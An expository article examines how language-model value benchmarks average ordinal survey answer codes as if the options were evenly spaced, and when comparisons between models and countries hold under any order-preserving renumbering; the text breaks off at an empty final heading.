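# Treating ordinal survey responses as interval data in language-model value benchmarks

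## How value benchmarks turn survey answers into scores

A value benchmark tests how closely the opinions in a language model's answers match those of a country or another group of people. Researchers usually take the questions from an existing opinion survey, which provides tested wording and answers from thousands of people. They ask the model the same questions, convert both sets of answers into numbers, and calculate a score. A finding that a model is closer to Americans than to Iranians comes from this kind of calculation.

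A typical survey question offers a short list of ordered replies, for instance from "very important" to "not at all important", which the data file records as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The numbers give the order of the replies, but the survey does not establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Many commonly used scores are still calculated by adding, subtracting or averaging the numbers as if the steps were equal.

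### The surveys and their answer codes

Most of the material comes from a few long-running projects. The World Values Survey (WVS) grew out of the European Values Study (EVS) and has run in waves since 1981. It has covered over 120 countries containing almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to the University of Michigan Center for Political Studies' project page, *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Its eighth wave began in January 2024, but the benchmarks described here mostly use the seventh, from 2017 to 2022. In that period, the EVS was responsible for European countries and the WVS for the rest of the world. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social-science institute, combines their results for 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The EVS began fieldwork for a new wave in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026* outline.

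The European Social Survey (ESS), a separate project that dates from 2001, interviews new samples of people in more than thirty countries every two years (European Social Survey, *About ESS*). In the twelfth round, interviewers meet only half of the sample from the start, and the ESS invites the other half to fill in the questionnaire online or on paper (European Social Survey, 2026).

Interviewers using the World Values Survey's master questionnaire ask respondents how important family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion are in their lives. Each question offers four ordered replies, called answer options. The interviewer records the chosen option as an answer code, the whole number that represents it in the data file. Here 1 means "very important" and 4 means "not at all important", so a higher code means less importance.

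In a later block, respondents are asked whether actions such as cheating on taxes, divorce and the death penalty can ever be justified. They pick a number from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable", and the numbers in between have no labels. In the American data from the World Values Survey (2024), 52.6 percent of respondents chose 1 for violence against other people and 10.4 percent chose 5.

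For the importance of friends, the American data of the World Values Survey (2024) and the Chinese and German data of the World Values Survey (2023) contain the following shares, before any weighting:

| Answer code | Answer option | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very important | 48.0% | 35.5% | 59.8% |
| 2 | Rather important | 41.1% | 56.1% | 37.0% |
| 3 | Not very important | 9.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% |
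| 4 | Not at all important | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The few remaining respondents either gave no answer, which the WVS codes as −2, or did not know, which it codes as −1. A researcher has to remove these negative codes before calculating anything.

The codes are a convenience for recording answers, and the same code can stand for different words in different surveys. In the European Values Study's *Master Questionnaire CAWI mode* (2018), the version for online use, code 2 on the importance item stands for "quite important" and code 3 for "not important". Both surveys use the numbers 2 and 3, so the codes don't show whether "quite" and "not" are as far apart as "rather" and "not very".

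### Getting an answer out of a model

Unlike people, who each answer a survey once, a model can answer it any number of times. Researchers have settled on three ways of collecting its answers.

The simplest way to get a survey answer from a model is to ask once. The researcher gives the model the question, a numbered list of options and an instruction to reply with only the number. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) includes such prompts for a question about the importance of religion. In one version, 1 means "very important", and in another it means "not at all important". The reply is a single answer code, which doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different answer.

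At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The reply hardly varies if the software always takes the most probable token, but the same question can produce different replies if the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A researcher can then repeat the question and count the replies, much as a pollster counts respondents. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put each of their ESS questions to ten commercial models 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave uniform answers on 77 percent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 on only 15 percent, so a single reply from the DeepSeek model would have depended partly on chance. For their main results, they kept only the most frequent reply to each question.

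The remaining method uses the model's probabilities instead of its replies. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, label the options A, B, C and so on and look up the probability the model gives each letter as its next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, with the other half spread over other tokens. After rescaling, the shares are 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent, which a researcher can compare with the shares of a country's respondents who chose each option.

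All three methods are in regular use. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tabulates 25 studies that gave survey questions to language models. Ten took one reply per question, eight took repeated samples (between 5 and 100), and five used the probabilities of the answer options. Of the other two, one used the ten most probable tokens and one did not specify its method.

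None of this assumes anything about the spacing between response options. The table of shares above would be equally correct with letters instead of numbers. The assumption enters at the next step, when someone calculates with the codes.

### What the numbers can mean

Numbers in a data file carry different amounts of information. In nominal data, they only name categories. For example, the World Values Survey gives each political party a number, but a higher number doesn't mean the party has more of anything.

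In ordinal data, the order of the values has meaning but the size of the steps between them does not. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because the runner in second place may have finished a tenth of a second behind the winner and a minute ahead of the runner in third. In interval data, equal numerical differences stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example, since a rise from 10 to 15 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 25. Year of birth, which the WVS also records, is another.

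Value questions with ranked replies produce ordinal data, and the steps between codes can be unequal. One WVS item makes this visible because its options name frequencies. It asks how often respondents attend religious services, and the codes run from 1 for "more than once a week" through 2 for "once a week", 3 for "once a month" and 5 for "once a year" to 7 for "never, practically never". Codes 2 and 3 differ by about forty services a year, while codes 5 and 6 ("less often") differ by less than one. Options such as "rather important" and "not very important" don't name quantities, so the size of the step between them is unknown.

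A scoring is any assignment of increasing numbers to a question's answer options, and a gap is the difference between the numbers assigned to two neighbouring options. The answer codes 1, 2, 3 and 4 are one scoring, with three gaps of 1. The numbers 1, 2, 12 and 13 are another scoring that keeps the options in the same order. The equal-spacing assumption is that all gaps of a question are the same size. Anyone who averages or subtracts answer codes and reads the result as an amount of opinion makes this assumption. Many benchmarks first rescale the codes to run from 0 to 1, but the rescaled codes 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 are still evenly spaced.

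### What benchmark authors say about it

The people who build these benchmarks know that they are assuming equal spacing between answer options. Santurkar and colleagues, who drew their OpinionQA dataset from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, wanted a score that respects the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", they argue, a model that always answers "a fair amount" should score as closer to the group than one that always answers "not at all". Their measure requires a distance between any two options, so "we simply map them to the corresponding positive integers". They leave out refusals and compare them separately, and they give a hedging reply at the end of the list, such as "neither", the mean of the other codes. Their argument is a good reason to use the order of the options, but any increasing set of numbers would satisfy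 it.

WorldValuesBench is a dataset of more than 20 million examples from the WVS. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), who built it, write that the answer codes "can arguably be considered interval data" and treat them that way "to ease the quantitative evaluation". They first rearranged codes that were out of order. For example, one WVS question asks whether respondents live better than their parents did, and it codes "better off" as 1, "worse off" as 2 and "about the same" as 3. The researchers had no comparable basis for correcting the spacing between codes.

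Wightman and colleagues' alignment score measures how closely a model's answers match those of a group. They are the most direct about the score's assumption, noting beside the formula that equal distances between the answers are "implicitly assumed".

Some papers use the word "ordinal" for calculations that treat responses as interval data. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) rejects plain accuracy because it ignores the "relative ordinal distances" between options, and instead uses the absolute distance between the model's option and the one people chose most often. Ordinal data have an order but no distances, so these distances can only come from the numbers assigned to the options. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports an "ordinal alignment" score, which is one minus the mean absolute difference between codes divided by the range.

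Benchmarks that average response codes follow a long-standing practice in survey research. The ESS includes 21 short portraits of people, and respondents rate each from 1, "very much like me", to 6, "not like me at all". The GESIS documentation defines the score for each value, such as security or tradition, as the mean of the raw ratings.

### The scores in use

How far the assumption reaches depends on the kind of score. Counting the entries in Libovický's table gives a rough picture:

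| Kind of score | What the researcher calculates | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean differences | How far the model's number lies from people's, often as a squared or absolute difference | 5 |
| Accuracy | How often the model picks the same option as the people it is compared with | 5 |
| Wasserstein distance | The least total movement, share moved times distance, that turns one answer distribution into the other | 2 |
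| Divergences | How much the two sets of shares differ, option by option, whatever the order of the options | 2 |
| Correlation | Whether the two series of numbers rise and fall together | 1 |
| Fixation index | How much of the variation in answers lies between groups and how much within them | 1 |
| None listed | | 9 |

Of the sixteen studies with a score in the table, eight use mean differences, Wasserstein distance or correlation, which depend on the size of the gaps between answer codes. Seven use accuracy or divergences, which would stay the same if a researcher replaced every code with a letter. Of the nine studies with no score listed, five use the Political Compass or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which have their own scoring keys.

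Later papers have not settled on one kind of score. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports both accuracy and Wasserstein distance. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance for a Pew poll but total variation distance for American and German election surveys. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, regardless of how far each answer moves. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages a Wasserstein distance and a Jensen–Shannon distance. The latter is based on a divergence and ignores the gaps between answer options, so only half of the result depends on them. *ExpertIVS* (2026) uses a coarse form of accuracy, merging "strongly agree" with "agree" before checking whether the model and respondent match.

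The scores that ignore the distances between the numbers assigned to answers also ignore the order of the answers, so they treat a near miss the same as a complete reversal. Dropping every score that uses those numbers would therefore be premature, and it would be unnecessary if different spacing would have given the same results.

Unequal gaps between answer codes can change how countries rank. With the original, equally spaced codes and missing answers left out, the average for the importance of friends is 1.43 in Germany, 1.63 in the United States and 1.73 in China. Lower averages mean greater importance, so friends seem to matter most to Germans and least to the Chinese. No choice of gaps can reverse the order of Germany and the United States, but some reverse the order of the United States and China. With the codes 1, 2, 12 and 13, for example, the American average becomes 2.57 and the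 Chinese average 2.47. If the outer two gaps are equal, the middle one must be at least about five and a half times as wide as each of them to cause this reversal. The survey data alone do not rule out such gaps. It is therefore worth checking whether unequal gaps would change any benchmark result that depends on the codes.

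## What ordinal data permit, and the dispute over the rule

Researchers have argued since the 1940s about whether numbers that only record an order may be averaged. The rule against averaging them comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for years whether human sensations, such as loudness, can be measured, and never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the committee members were really disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed counting any assignment of numbers by a rule as measurement, and then asking what kind of scale the rule produces.

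### Scale types

Stevens distinguished four types of scale by the changes a researcher can make to the numbers without losing information. Later writers call these changes permitted transformations.

| Scale | Permitted transformation | Example | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | Numbers on football shirts | Number of cases, mode |
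| Ordinal | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Coefficient of variation |

The last column is cumulative, so a researcher with interval data may also use the median and the mode. Stevens chose the statistics for each scale by how they behave under the transformations that scale permits. Any renumbering that keeps the order leaves the same person in the middle of a group, but a person whose answer equals the mean may not stay at the mean.

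Replies such as "very important" and "rather important" form an ordinal scale, so any scores that preserve their order, such as 1, 2, 12 and 13, carry the same information as the answer codes.

Stevens was less strict than many of his followers. He admitted that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that "in the strictest propriety" psychologists ought not to average the scores. But he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. He added that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

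### Meaningful statements

Stevens wrote about which statistics suit which scales. Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes in 1963, and David Krantz and colleagues from 1971, applied the same idea to statements, calling a statement meaningful if its truth does not change under any permitted transformation. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, explains this with heights. "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" is meaningful because it is true in inches exactly when it is true in centimetres. "Ada is three taller than Boris" is not, because three inches and three feet are different amounts.

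Suppose ten people say how important politics is in their lives. Two choose code 2, four choose 3 ("not very important") and four choose 4. The median is 3 and the mean is 3.2. If we replace the codes 1 to 4 with 1, 2, 12 and 13, the median becomes 12 and the mean becomes 10.4.

Both "the median is 3" and "the mean is 3.2" are now literally false. The median can be restated without a number, as "the people in the middle of the group chose 'not very important'", which stays true under every scoring. The mean cannot be restated this way. It is above the number for "not very important" with the original codes and below it with the new ones, so the answers alone do not determine which side of that option the average falls on.

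If a group has an even number of people and the middle two chose different options, software usually reports the median as the number halfway between them. Stevens warned against this kind of interpolation because it, too, relies on the spacing between the options.

### Lord's football numbers

The best-known attack on the rule is a comic story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953). A retired professor sells shirt numbers to university football teams from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that the 1,600 numbers they bought are too low. The professor objects that shirt numbers are only labels and that nobody can add them, but a statistician adds them anyway.

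The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, and the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The mean of a random sample of 1,600 would typically miss 54.3 by about 16/√1600, or 0.4. The freshmen's mean misses by 4, ten times as much. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, the probability of a miss that large is at most 1 in 100, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. When the professor protests that these are not even ordinal numbers, the statistician answers that the calculation holds regardless of what the numbers represent.

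The calculation is sound and its conclusion is useful, although it averages nominal data. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) explains why this does not refute Stevens. The shirt numbers identify players, but they also show how strongly the machine favours low numbers, and the mean measures that bias on an interval scale. The statistician therefore learns about the machine but nothing about the players, such as whether the freshmen are worse at football.

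James Townsend and Gregory Ashby, who took Stevens's side in 1984, had made a related reply. In Zand Scholten and Borsboom's summary, anyone can do arithmetic on labels, but the results do not refer to anything in the world. That is too strong in Lord's case, where the result does refer to the machine. Lord also conceded in a 1954 follow-up that someone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property that doesn't depend on the chosen scale should use non-parametric statistics, which usually work with ranks. Most people who later cited the story overlooked this concession.

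### Differences in codes and differences in attitude

Lord's story raises two questions that people in the dispute often confuse. One is whether a statistical test on the codes gives false alarms only as often as it should. The other is whether a difference in the codes shows a difference in the attitude behind them.

Mayo-Wilson distinguishes conclusions about answers from conclusions about satisfaction with the example of a chief executive who surveys 50 employees about their company's sexual harassment policies. On a scale from 1 ("completely dissatisfied") to 7 ("completely satisfied"), the men average 3.2 and the women 2.1, and the difference is statistically significant. The executive may conclude that men and women give different patterns of answers. To conclude that men are more satisfied on average, the executive also needs an assumption about how the seven numbers relate to satisfaction.

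The gap between the two is wider when researchers compare differences, as benchmarks do when they rank groups by their distance from a model. Mayo-Wilson takes an example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Two groups try to recall letters after a short and a longer delay. The share recalled falls by about 0.25 in group A and about 0.08 in group B, so group A seems to forget faster. But if recall drops steeply over one range of memory strength and hardly at all over another, memory strength could have fallen by 0.2 in group A and 0.3 in group B, even though stronger memory always means better recall.

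Some benchmark claims need only correct conclusions about the numeric codes. For example, "the model picks the first option more often than Germans do" would be equally true if the options were labeled with letters instead of numbers. But the usual headline claim, that a model's values are closer to one country's than to another's, is about distances between attitudes, so a correct test on the codes is not enough to support it.

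### Scale type and the question asked

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that data do not have a fixed scale type. They give the example of a conference reception where guests received numbered raffle tickets on arrival and correctly interpreted the winning number, 126, in three ways. One guest used it as a label when she compared it with her own ticket, then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. Another guest, who held ticket 56, used only the order when he concluded that he had arrived too early to win.

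The count was a valid reading because the guests knew the staff had handed out tickets consecutively, starting at 1. A benchmark that treats answer codes as interval data would need similar knowledge about the gaps between answers, which the survey's codebook doesn't provide. Velleman and Wilkinson would not dispute that this needs checking. They want analysts to choose methods based on the question, then ask whether the data could plausibly have the scale their conclusion requires.

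Their point about approximation is harder to answer. Following the statistician John Tukey, they note that an instrument with small calibration errors doesn't have exactly equal intervals either, and that treating its readings as merely ordinal would discard much of their information. The damage from unequal gaps comes in degrees, even though Townsend and Ashby were right, as a matter of definition, that "meaningfulness is an all-or-none concept". On the question about friends, gaps that differed by a tenth would leave the United States and China in the same order, and only very uneven ones would reverse it. The approximation argument therefore depends on evidence about how uneven the gaps are.

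Velleman and Wilkinson also argue, as Stevens did with his "pragmatic sanction", that scientists have often averaged ordinal data and obtained useful results. Such experience supports averaging in fields where someone can check the result against an outcome, such as whether patients recover, but few value benchmarks have such an outcome.

### Robust tests and summed scales

Medical educators later had the same dispute about Likert items, which ask people to rate a statement on a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Jamieson (2004), in *Likert scales*, complained that authors average such ratings without saying that they assume equal intervals. Borrowing an argument from a paper on surgical statistics, she wrote that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". She recommended using the median or mode, with non-parametric tests.

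Carifio and Perla (2008) answered in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales* that simulations had already settled the matter. In such a simulation, researchers draw the data for several groups from the same distribution, run a test and count how often it detects a difference that isn't there. The F-test, which compares group averages, stays close to its intended error rate even when the data depart far from its assumptions. Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, also defended the standard tests as robust, drawing on work going back to Egon Pearson's 1931 study of non-normal data.

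The simulations establish the test's error rates, but not whether its conclusions about attitudes are right. Suppose that the American and Chinese shares on the friends question came from random samples of 3,000 people each. With the codes 1 to 4, the American average is 0.10 lower, about six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so the test implies that friends matter more to Americans. With the numbers 1, 2, 102 and 103, the American average is about 2.0 higher, or 2.7 standard errors, and the same test implies the opposite. Its error rates are fine in both cases. Hardly anyone would believe that the middle gap is a hundred times as wide as its neighbours, but the reason for rejecting that spacing has to come from outside the test. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) have simulated less extreme cases in which the groups' average codes reverse the order of their average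 attitudes.

Carifio and Perla also distinguish a single Likert item from a Likert scale, which adds up a person's answers to several related items. They say that a scale of at least eight such items yields interval data, and that researchers should analyse single items "only … very rarely". Even if they are right, their argument gives little support to benchmarks that compare a model with a country one question at a time. Averaging the resulting distances over a hundred questions on religion, work and politics does not create a Likert scale, because the questions do not measure the same thing.

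Even on a proper scale, adding up answers does not make the gaps between options equal. If four options are numbered 1 to 4, a person who answers 1 and 3 has the same total as one who answers 2 twice. If the same options are numbered 1, 2, 12 and 13, which keeps their order, the totals are 13 and 4. A long scale has many possible totals, and unequal gaps may partly cancel out if they differ from item to item. But if all the items offer the same options, the gaps may be uneven in the same way on every item, and adding more items won't fix that.

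Jamieson's remedies also have limits. The median American and the median Chinese respondent both call friends "rather important", so the median can't separate the two countries. A rank test can, but it imposes its own spacing on the options. It replaces each answer with its rank in the combined sample, with ties sharing the average rank, and then averages the ranks. The gap between two neighbouring options is then half the number of people who chose either of them. If both countries are weighted equally, the gap between "very important" and "rather important" is more than nine times as wide as the gap between the last two options, because few people chose those two.

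The statistician Thomas Lumley makes this objection in *Ordinal data* (notstatschat, 2025). A rank test gives the same result for any codes that keep the responses in order, but other scorings with the same order can give a different result. According to an earlier notstatschat post (2021), a rank test will put two groups in order whether or not that order makes sense. Stevens had similarly said that rank correlation assumes equal intervals between ranks.

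### Defining closeness by the codes

Benchmark designers could avoid the question about attitudes by defining "closeness" as closeness in answer codes, which would leave no hidden distance that the score could misrepresent. This is a form of operationalism, the view that the procedure for measuring a quantity also defines it. The psychometrician Louis Guttman, whom Velleman and Wilkinson quote, offered a related defence. He argued that an analyst needs to state a loss function, a rule for how much each kind of error counts, but doesn't need permission to use numbers.

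The defence is coherent, and it makes clear what an alignment score would mean. Suppose the score is one minus the difference in codes divided by their range. With four options coded 1 to 4, a model that misses a group's answer by one option scores 0.67, wherever the miss occurs. If the codes were 1, 2, 12 and 13, it would score 0.92 for confusing the first two options and 0.17 for confusing the middle two. Under the definition, neither scoring is more accurate. Choosing equally spaced codes means deciding to penalise every one-option miss equally, much as a university decides how many points separate an A from a B.

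A score of 0.80 would then mean only that the model's codes differ from the group's by an average of a fifth of the range. It would not mean that the model holds 80 percent of the group's values, and another set of numbers could neither confirm nor contradict the closeness it measures. Two benchmarks with different scorings could rank the same countries differently without disagreeing, because each would define closeness differently.

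Mayo-Wilson accepts a definition of this kind for memory research if the measured quantity is of interest in itself, for example because recall rates predict performance on other memory tasks. The same condition is reasonable for benchmarks. A score based on codes would meet it if the score predicted, say, how people in a country judge a model's advice. Without such evidence, the definition justifies the arithmetic but not the main claim about values.

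### The renumbering test

The psychologist Joel Michell, a prominent critic of measurement in psychology, shifted the argument from whether researchers may calculate a mean to which conclusions validly follow from it. In 1990 he granted that Stevens's rule against averaging had some merit, because "ordinal data alone entails nothing about means". *Against Prohibition* (Larroulet Philippi, 2022) shows that ordinal data alone sometimes do entail something about means.

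The counterexample comes from the economist Richard Easterlin's figures on happiness in the United States. In the highest income group, 4 percent said they were "not very happy", and 41 percent chose either that or "fairly happy". In the lowest income group, the shares were 13 and 68 percent. The richer group has a smaller cumulative share at both points, which is called stochastic dominance. One could turn the poorer group's answers into the richer group's by moving people only to happier options, and every such move raises the average as long as happier options have higher numbers. It is therefore valid to conclude that the richer group has the higher average, even though nobody knows the gaps between the options.

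The test for any claim based on answer codes is therefore whether it stays true however the options are renumbered, provided each option still gets a higher number than the one before it. One counterexample is enough to show that a claim fails, but showing that it passes takes an argument that covers all scorings, like the one about moving people upwards. The new numbers for a given question must be the same for the model and every group, but they can differ between questions.

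Ordinal data support some claims about closeness, including the example that Santurkar and colleagues gave: "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is, because it lies between the other two under every scoring that keeps the order. Other comparisons depend on the spacing of the codes. If a model answers "rather important", one group always answers "very important" and another always answers "not very important", equally spaced codes make the model equally close to both groups. If the gap between "very important" and "rather important" is wider than the gap between "rather important" and "not very important", the model is closer to the second group, and if it is narrower, the model is closer to the first.

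The test assumes that an option stands for the same level of attitude in every group. People in different countries may understand "rather important" differently, and the test would not detect this. Some critics also doubt that attitudes are quantities at all, an objection that Larroulet Philippi examines at length in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* If they are right, there is no correct spacing between options to discover. The test avoids this dispute because a claim that passes it does not depend on any particular spacing.

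The test is also strict. Lumley warns that people who take it seriously must get used to finding most comparisons between two groups undefined. A claim that fails the test may still be true, since failure shows only that the order of the options doesn't settle it. Larroulet Philippi argues that researchers often know more than the order, and illustrates this with two sets of minerals on the ten-point hardness scale, {1, 2, 3, 8} and {2, 2, 3, 3}. Removing a 2 and a 3 from each leaves {1, 8} and {2, 3}. The first set is harder on average unless the single step from 1 to 2 is at least as large as the five steps from 3 to 8 together. Someone who thinks that unlikely has reason to believe the first set is harder on average, without believing that all the steps are equal.

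Some claims that fail the test are more uncertain than others. If the 8 were a 7, the step from 1 to 2 would only have to match four steps instead of five, so the conclusion would be less secure. When a benchmark claim fails, it is worth working out how uneven the gaps would have to be to overturn it, as with the order of the United States and China on the importance of friends.

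## Comparing average answers

Many benchmarks compare a model with a country by comparing averages. The researcher takes the mean of the answer codes that the country's respondents chose, takes the model's code or the mean of several, and subtracts one from the other. The sign of the difference shows which is higher. Researchers who only want to know how far apart the two are take the absolute value or the square.

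In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for users from ten countries. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then took each country's mean code on a related World Values Survey question, rescaled it to run from 1 to 5, and subtracted it from the advice rating, keeping the sign of the difference. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. It was 1.85 points more individualist for Nigeria and 0.43 points less for Japan. However, the subtraction mixes two scales, so a rating of 3 and a survey mean that rescales to 3 may not represent the same degree of individualism, and renumbering either scale alone would change the result.

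Libovický rescaled all codes to run from 0 to 1, squared the differences between the model's scores and the country's mean, and averaged the squares over 143 World Values Survey questions. Between countries, this measure ranges from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. A small Mistral model differed from the United States by 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its replies. When he used only its most probable reply, the difference was 0.188, which is larger than the difference between Americans and Iranians.

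### From shares to averages

How much a mean depends on the spacing of the options can be worked out exactly. Let F(k) be the cumulative share for option k, meaning the share of answers at or below it, and let g(k) be the gap between option k and the next one. Every respondent counts for at least the number of the lowest option. Those who chose something above option k, a share of 1 − F(k), also add the gap g(k). The mean is therefore

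mean = number of the lowest option + sum of g(k) × [1 − F(k)]

where the sum covers every option except the last. If we subtract the mean of group B from the mean of group A, the number of the lowest option cancels out:

mean of A − mean of B = sum of g(k) × [F_B(k) − F_A(k)]

Each gap counts in proportion to the difference between the two cumulative shares at that point. For the question about friends, without missing answers, the cumulative shares are:

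| Answers up to and including | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 59.9% | 48.2% | 35.5% |
| Rather important | 97.0% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Not very important | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The Chinese mean minus the American mean is 0.127 g(1) − 0.021 g(2) − 0.005 g(3). When the gaps are equal, the first term is larger than the other two combined, so the Chinese mean is higher. When the answers are numbered 1, 2, 12 and 13, the middle gap, g(2), is ten times as wide as the others. The second term is then larger than the first, so the American mean is higher.

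The American mean minus the German mean is 0.117 g(1) + 0.074 g(2) + 0.007 g(3). All three terms are positive, so the American mean is higher whatever the gaps are.

### When the order of two means is certain

The same reasoning works for any question. If A stochastically dominates B, no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so A has the higher mean under every scoring. In Easterlin's happiness figures, for example, the highest income group stochastically dominates the lowest. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the general result that any increasing function has a higher expected value for the dominating variable than for the dominated one.

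The converse also holds. If the cumulative shares cross, one term is positive and another is negative. Widening the gap in the positive term far enough makes A's mean higher, and doing the same in the negative term makes B's mean higher. The same mean is therefore higher under every scoring that preserves the order of the answers exactly when one distribution dominates the other.

*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a crossing with invented data on how often Marines and college students feel sad. With answers coded from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, but 30 percent of the Marines answer "always", compared with 20 percent of the students. Schnuerch and colleagues consider a comparison of means meaningful only if one distribution dominates the other, so they would reject this one.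 That seems too strict if the researcher knows anything about the distances between answers, because the Marines' mean would be higher only if the step from "often" to "always" were almost ten times as wide as each of the others.

*Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) points out that if both groups move from one option to the next at the same levels of attitude, dominance in the underlying attitudes implies dominance in the answers. Under that condition, if the answers cross, neither group's attitudes can be higher throughout.

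With a limited number of respondents or model replies, a small crossing may be due to chance. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore offer a statistical method for weighing the evidence for four possibilities: identical distributions, a uniform shift, dominance without a uniform shift, and no consistent order.

### One middle answer and a divided country

Suppose a question has three options. Half of a country's respondents choose the first and half choose the third, while a model always chooses the second. Three scorings give three different results:

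| Numbers for the options | People's mean | Model's mean | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 2 | People |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 | Model |

The model's mean minus the people's mean is half the first gap minus half the second, so which mean is higher depends only on which gap is wider. Coding the answers as 1, 2, 3 makes the means equal, which would count as perfect agreement even though no respondent gave the model's answer. A Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions, would not be zero here.

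*EvalMORAAL* (2025) uses eight three-option moral questions that Pew asked in 39 countries. It scores "morally acceptable" as +1, "morally unacceptable" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0. A country split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable therefore gets the same average as one where everyone answers "not a moral issue". Missing answers also count as 0, which pulls the average towards the middle. It isn't clear that "not a moral issue" belongs between the other two options, because someone who thinks divorce is not a moral issue may be more permissive than someone who has judged it acceptable.

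The three-option result extends to longer scales. If a model always gives the same answer and a country has people on both sides of it, the order of the options alone doesn't determine which has the higher mean. The model's cumulative share jumps from zero to 100 percent at its chosen option, while the country's is already above zero before that option and still below 100 percent at it, so the two shares cross. They must also cross if the model varies its answers but never picks either end option, as long as the country has people at both ends. A survey of a thousand or more people nearly always has someone at each end.

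Some of these failures matter much more than others. If a model always calls friends "rather important", its mean with the original codes is 2, compared with 1.63 for Americans. If the two outer gaps are equal, the middle gap would have to be about four and a half times as wide as either one to reverse the order. If the model always answers "not very important", its comparison with Germany also fails the test, but only because 0.1 percent of Germans chose "not at all important". The last gap would have to be more than a thousand times as wide as the others to reverse that order, so this failure doesn't matter in practice.

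### Why models' answers bunch together

A single middle answer is common partly because many researchers take only one reply per question, which puts all of the model's answers on one option. But repeating the question often produces the same reply, as Wightman and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6.

Describing a particular person to the model does not restore the missing variation. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey. People with the same profile still differ a great deal in their answers. When Suchecki and Florès repeated the questions for the same profile, the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation among those people. They conclude that the models give the answer typical of a profile, whereas a real person with that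 profile often gives a different one. Changing the profile varies the answers much more than repeating the question does, so a benchmark that uses many profiles is less affected.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' answers to World Values Survey questions had low variance and a bias that differed by topic. The literature review in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also reports that simulated samples understate variance.

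Low variance causes no difficulty if the model's answers cluster at one end of the scale. If a model always says that violence against other people is "never justifiable", the American mean is higher under every scoring, because nobody can choose a lower option. Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, found a similar result for cheating on taxes, where Llama 2 70B Chat gave "never justifiable" a probability of 97 percent and 82 percent of Americans chose it.

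On many topics, however, models avoid the ends of the scale. For *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models on 63 survey items and found fairly neutral answers on most topics, with progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended towards the midpoint. They also had the two highest alignment scores, 0.745 and 0.708, on the questions that all ten models answered. Their midpoint answers may have raised these scores, because the midpoint is never more than about half the scale away from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues checked how a model that always chose the midpoint would score. They concluded that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain their main findings, but could partly explain the patterns for these two models.

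### Which country is nearest

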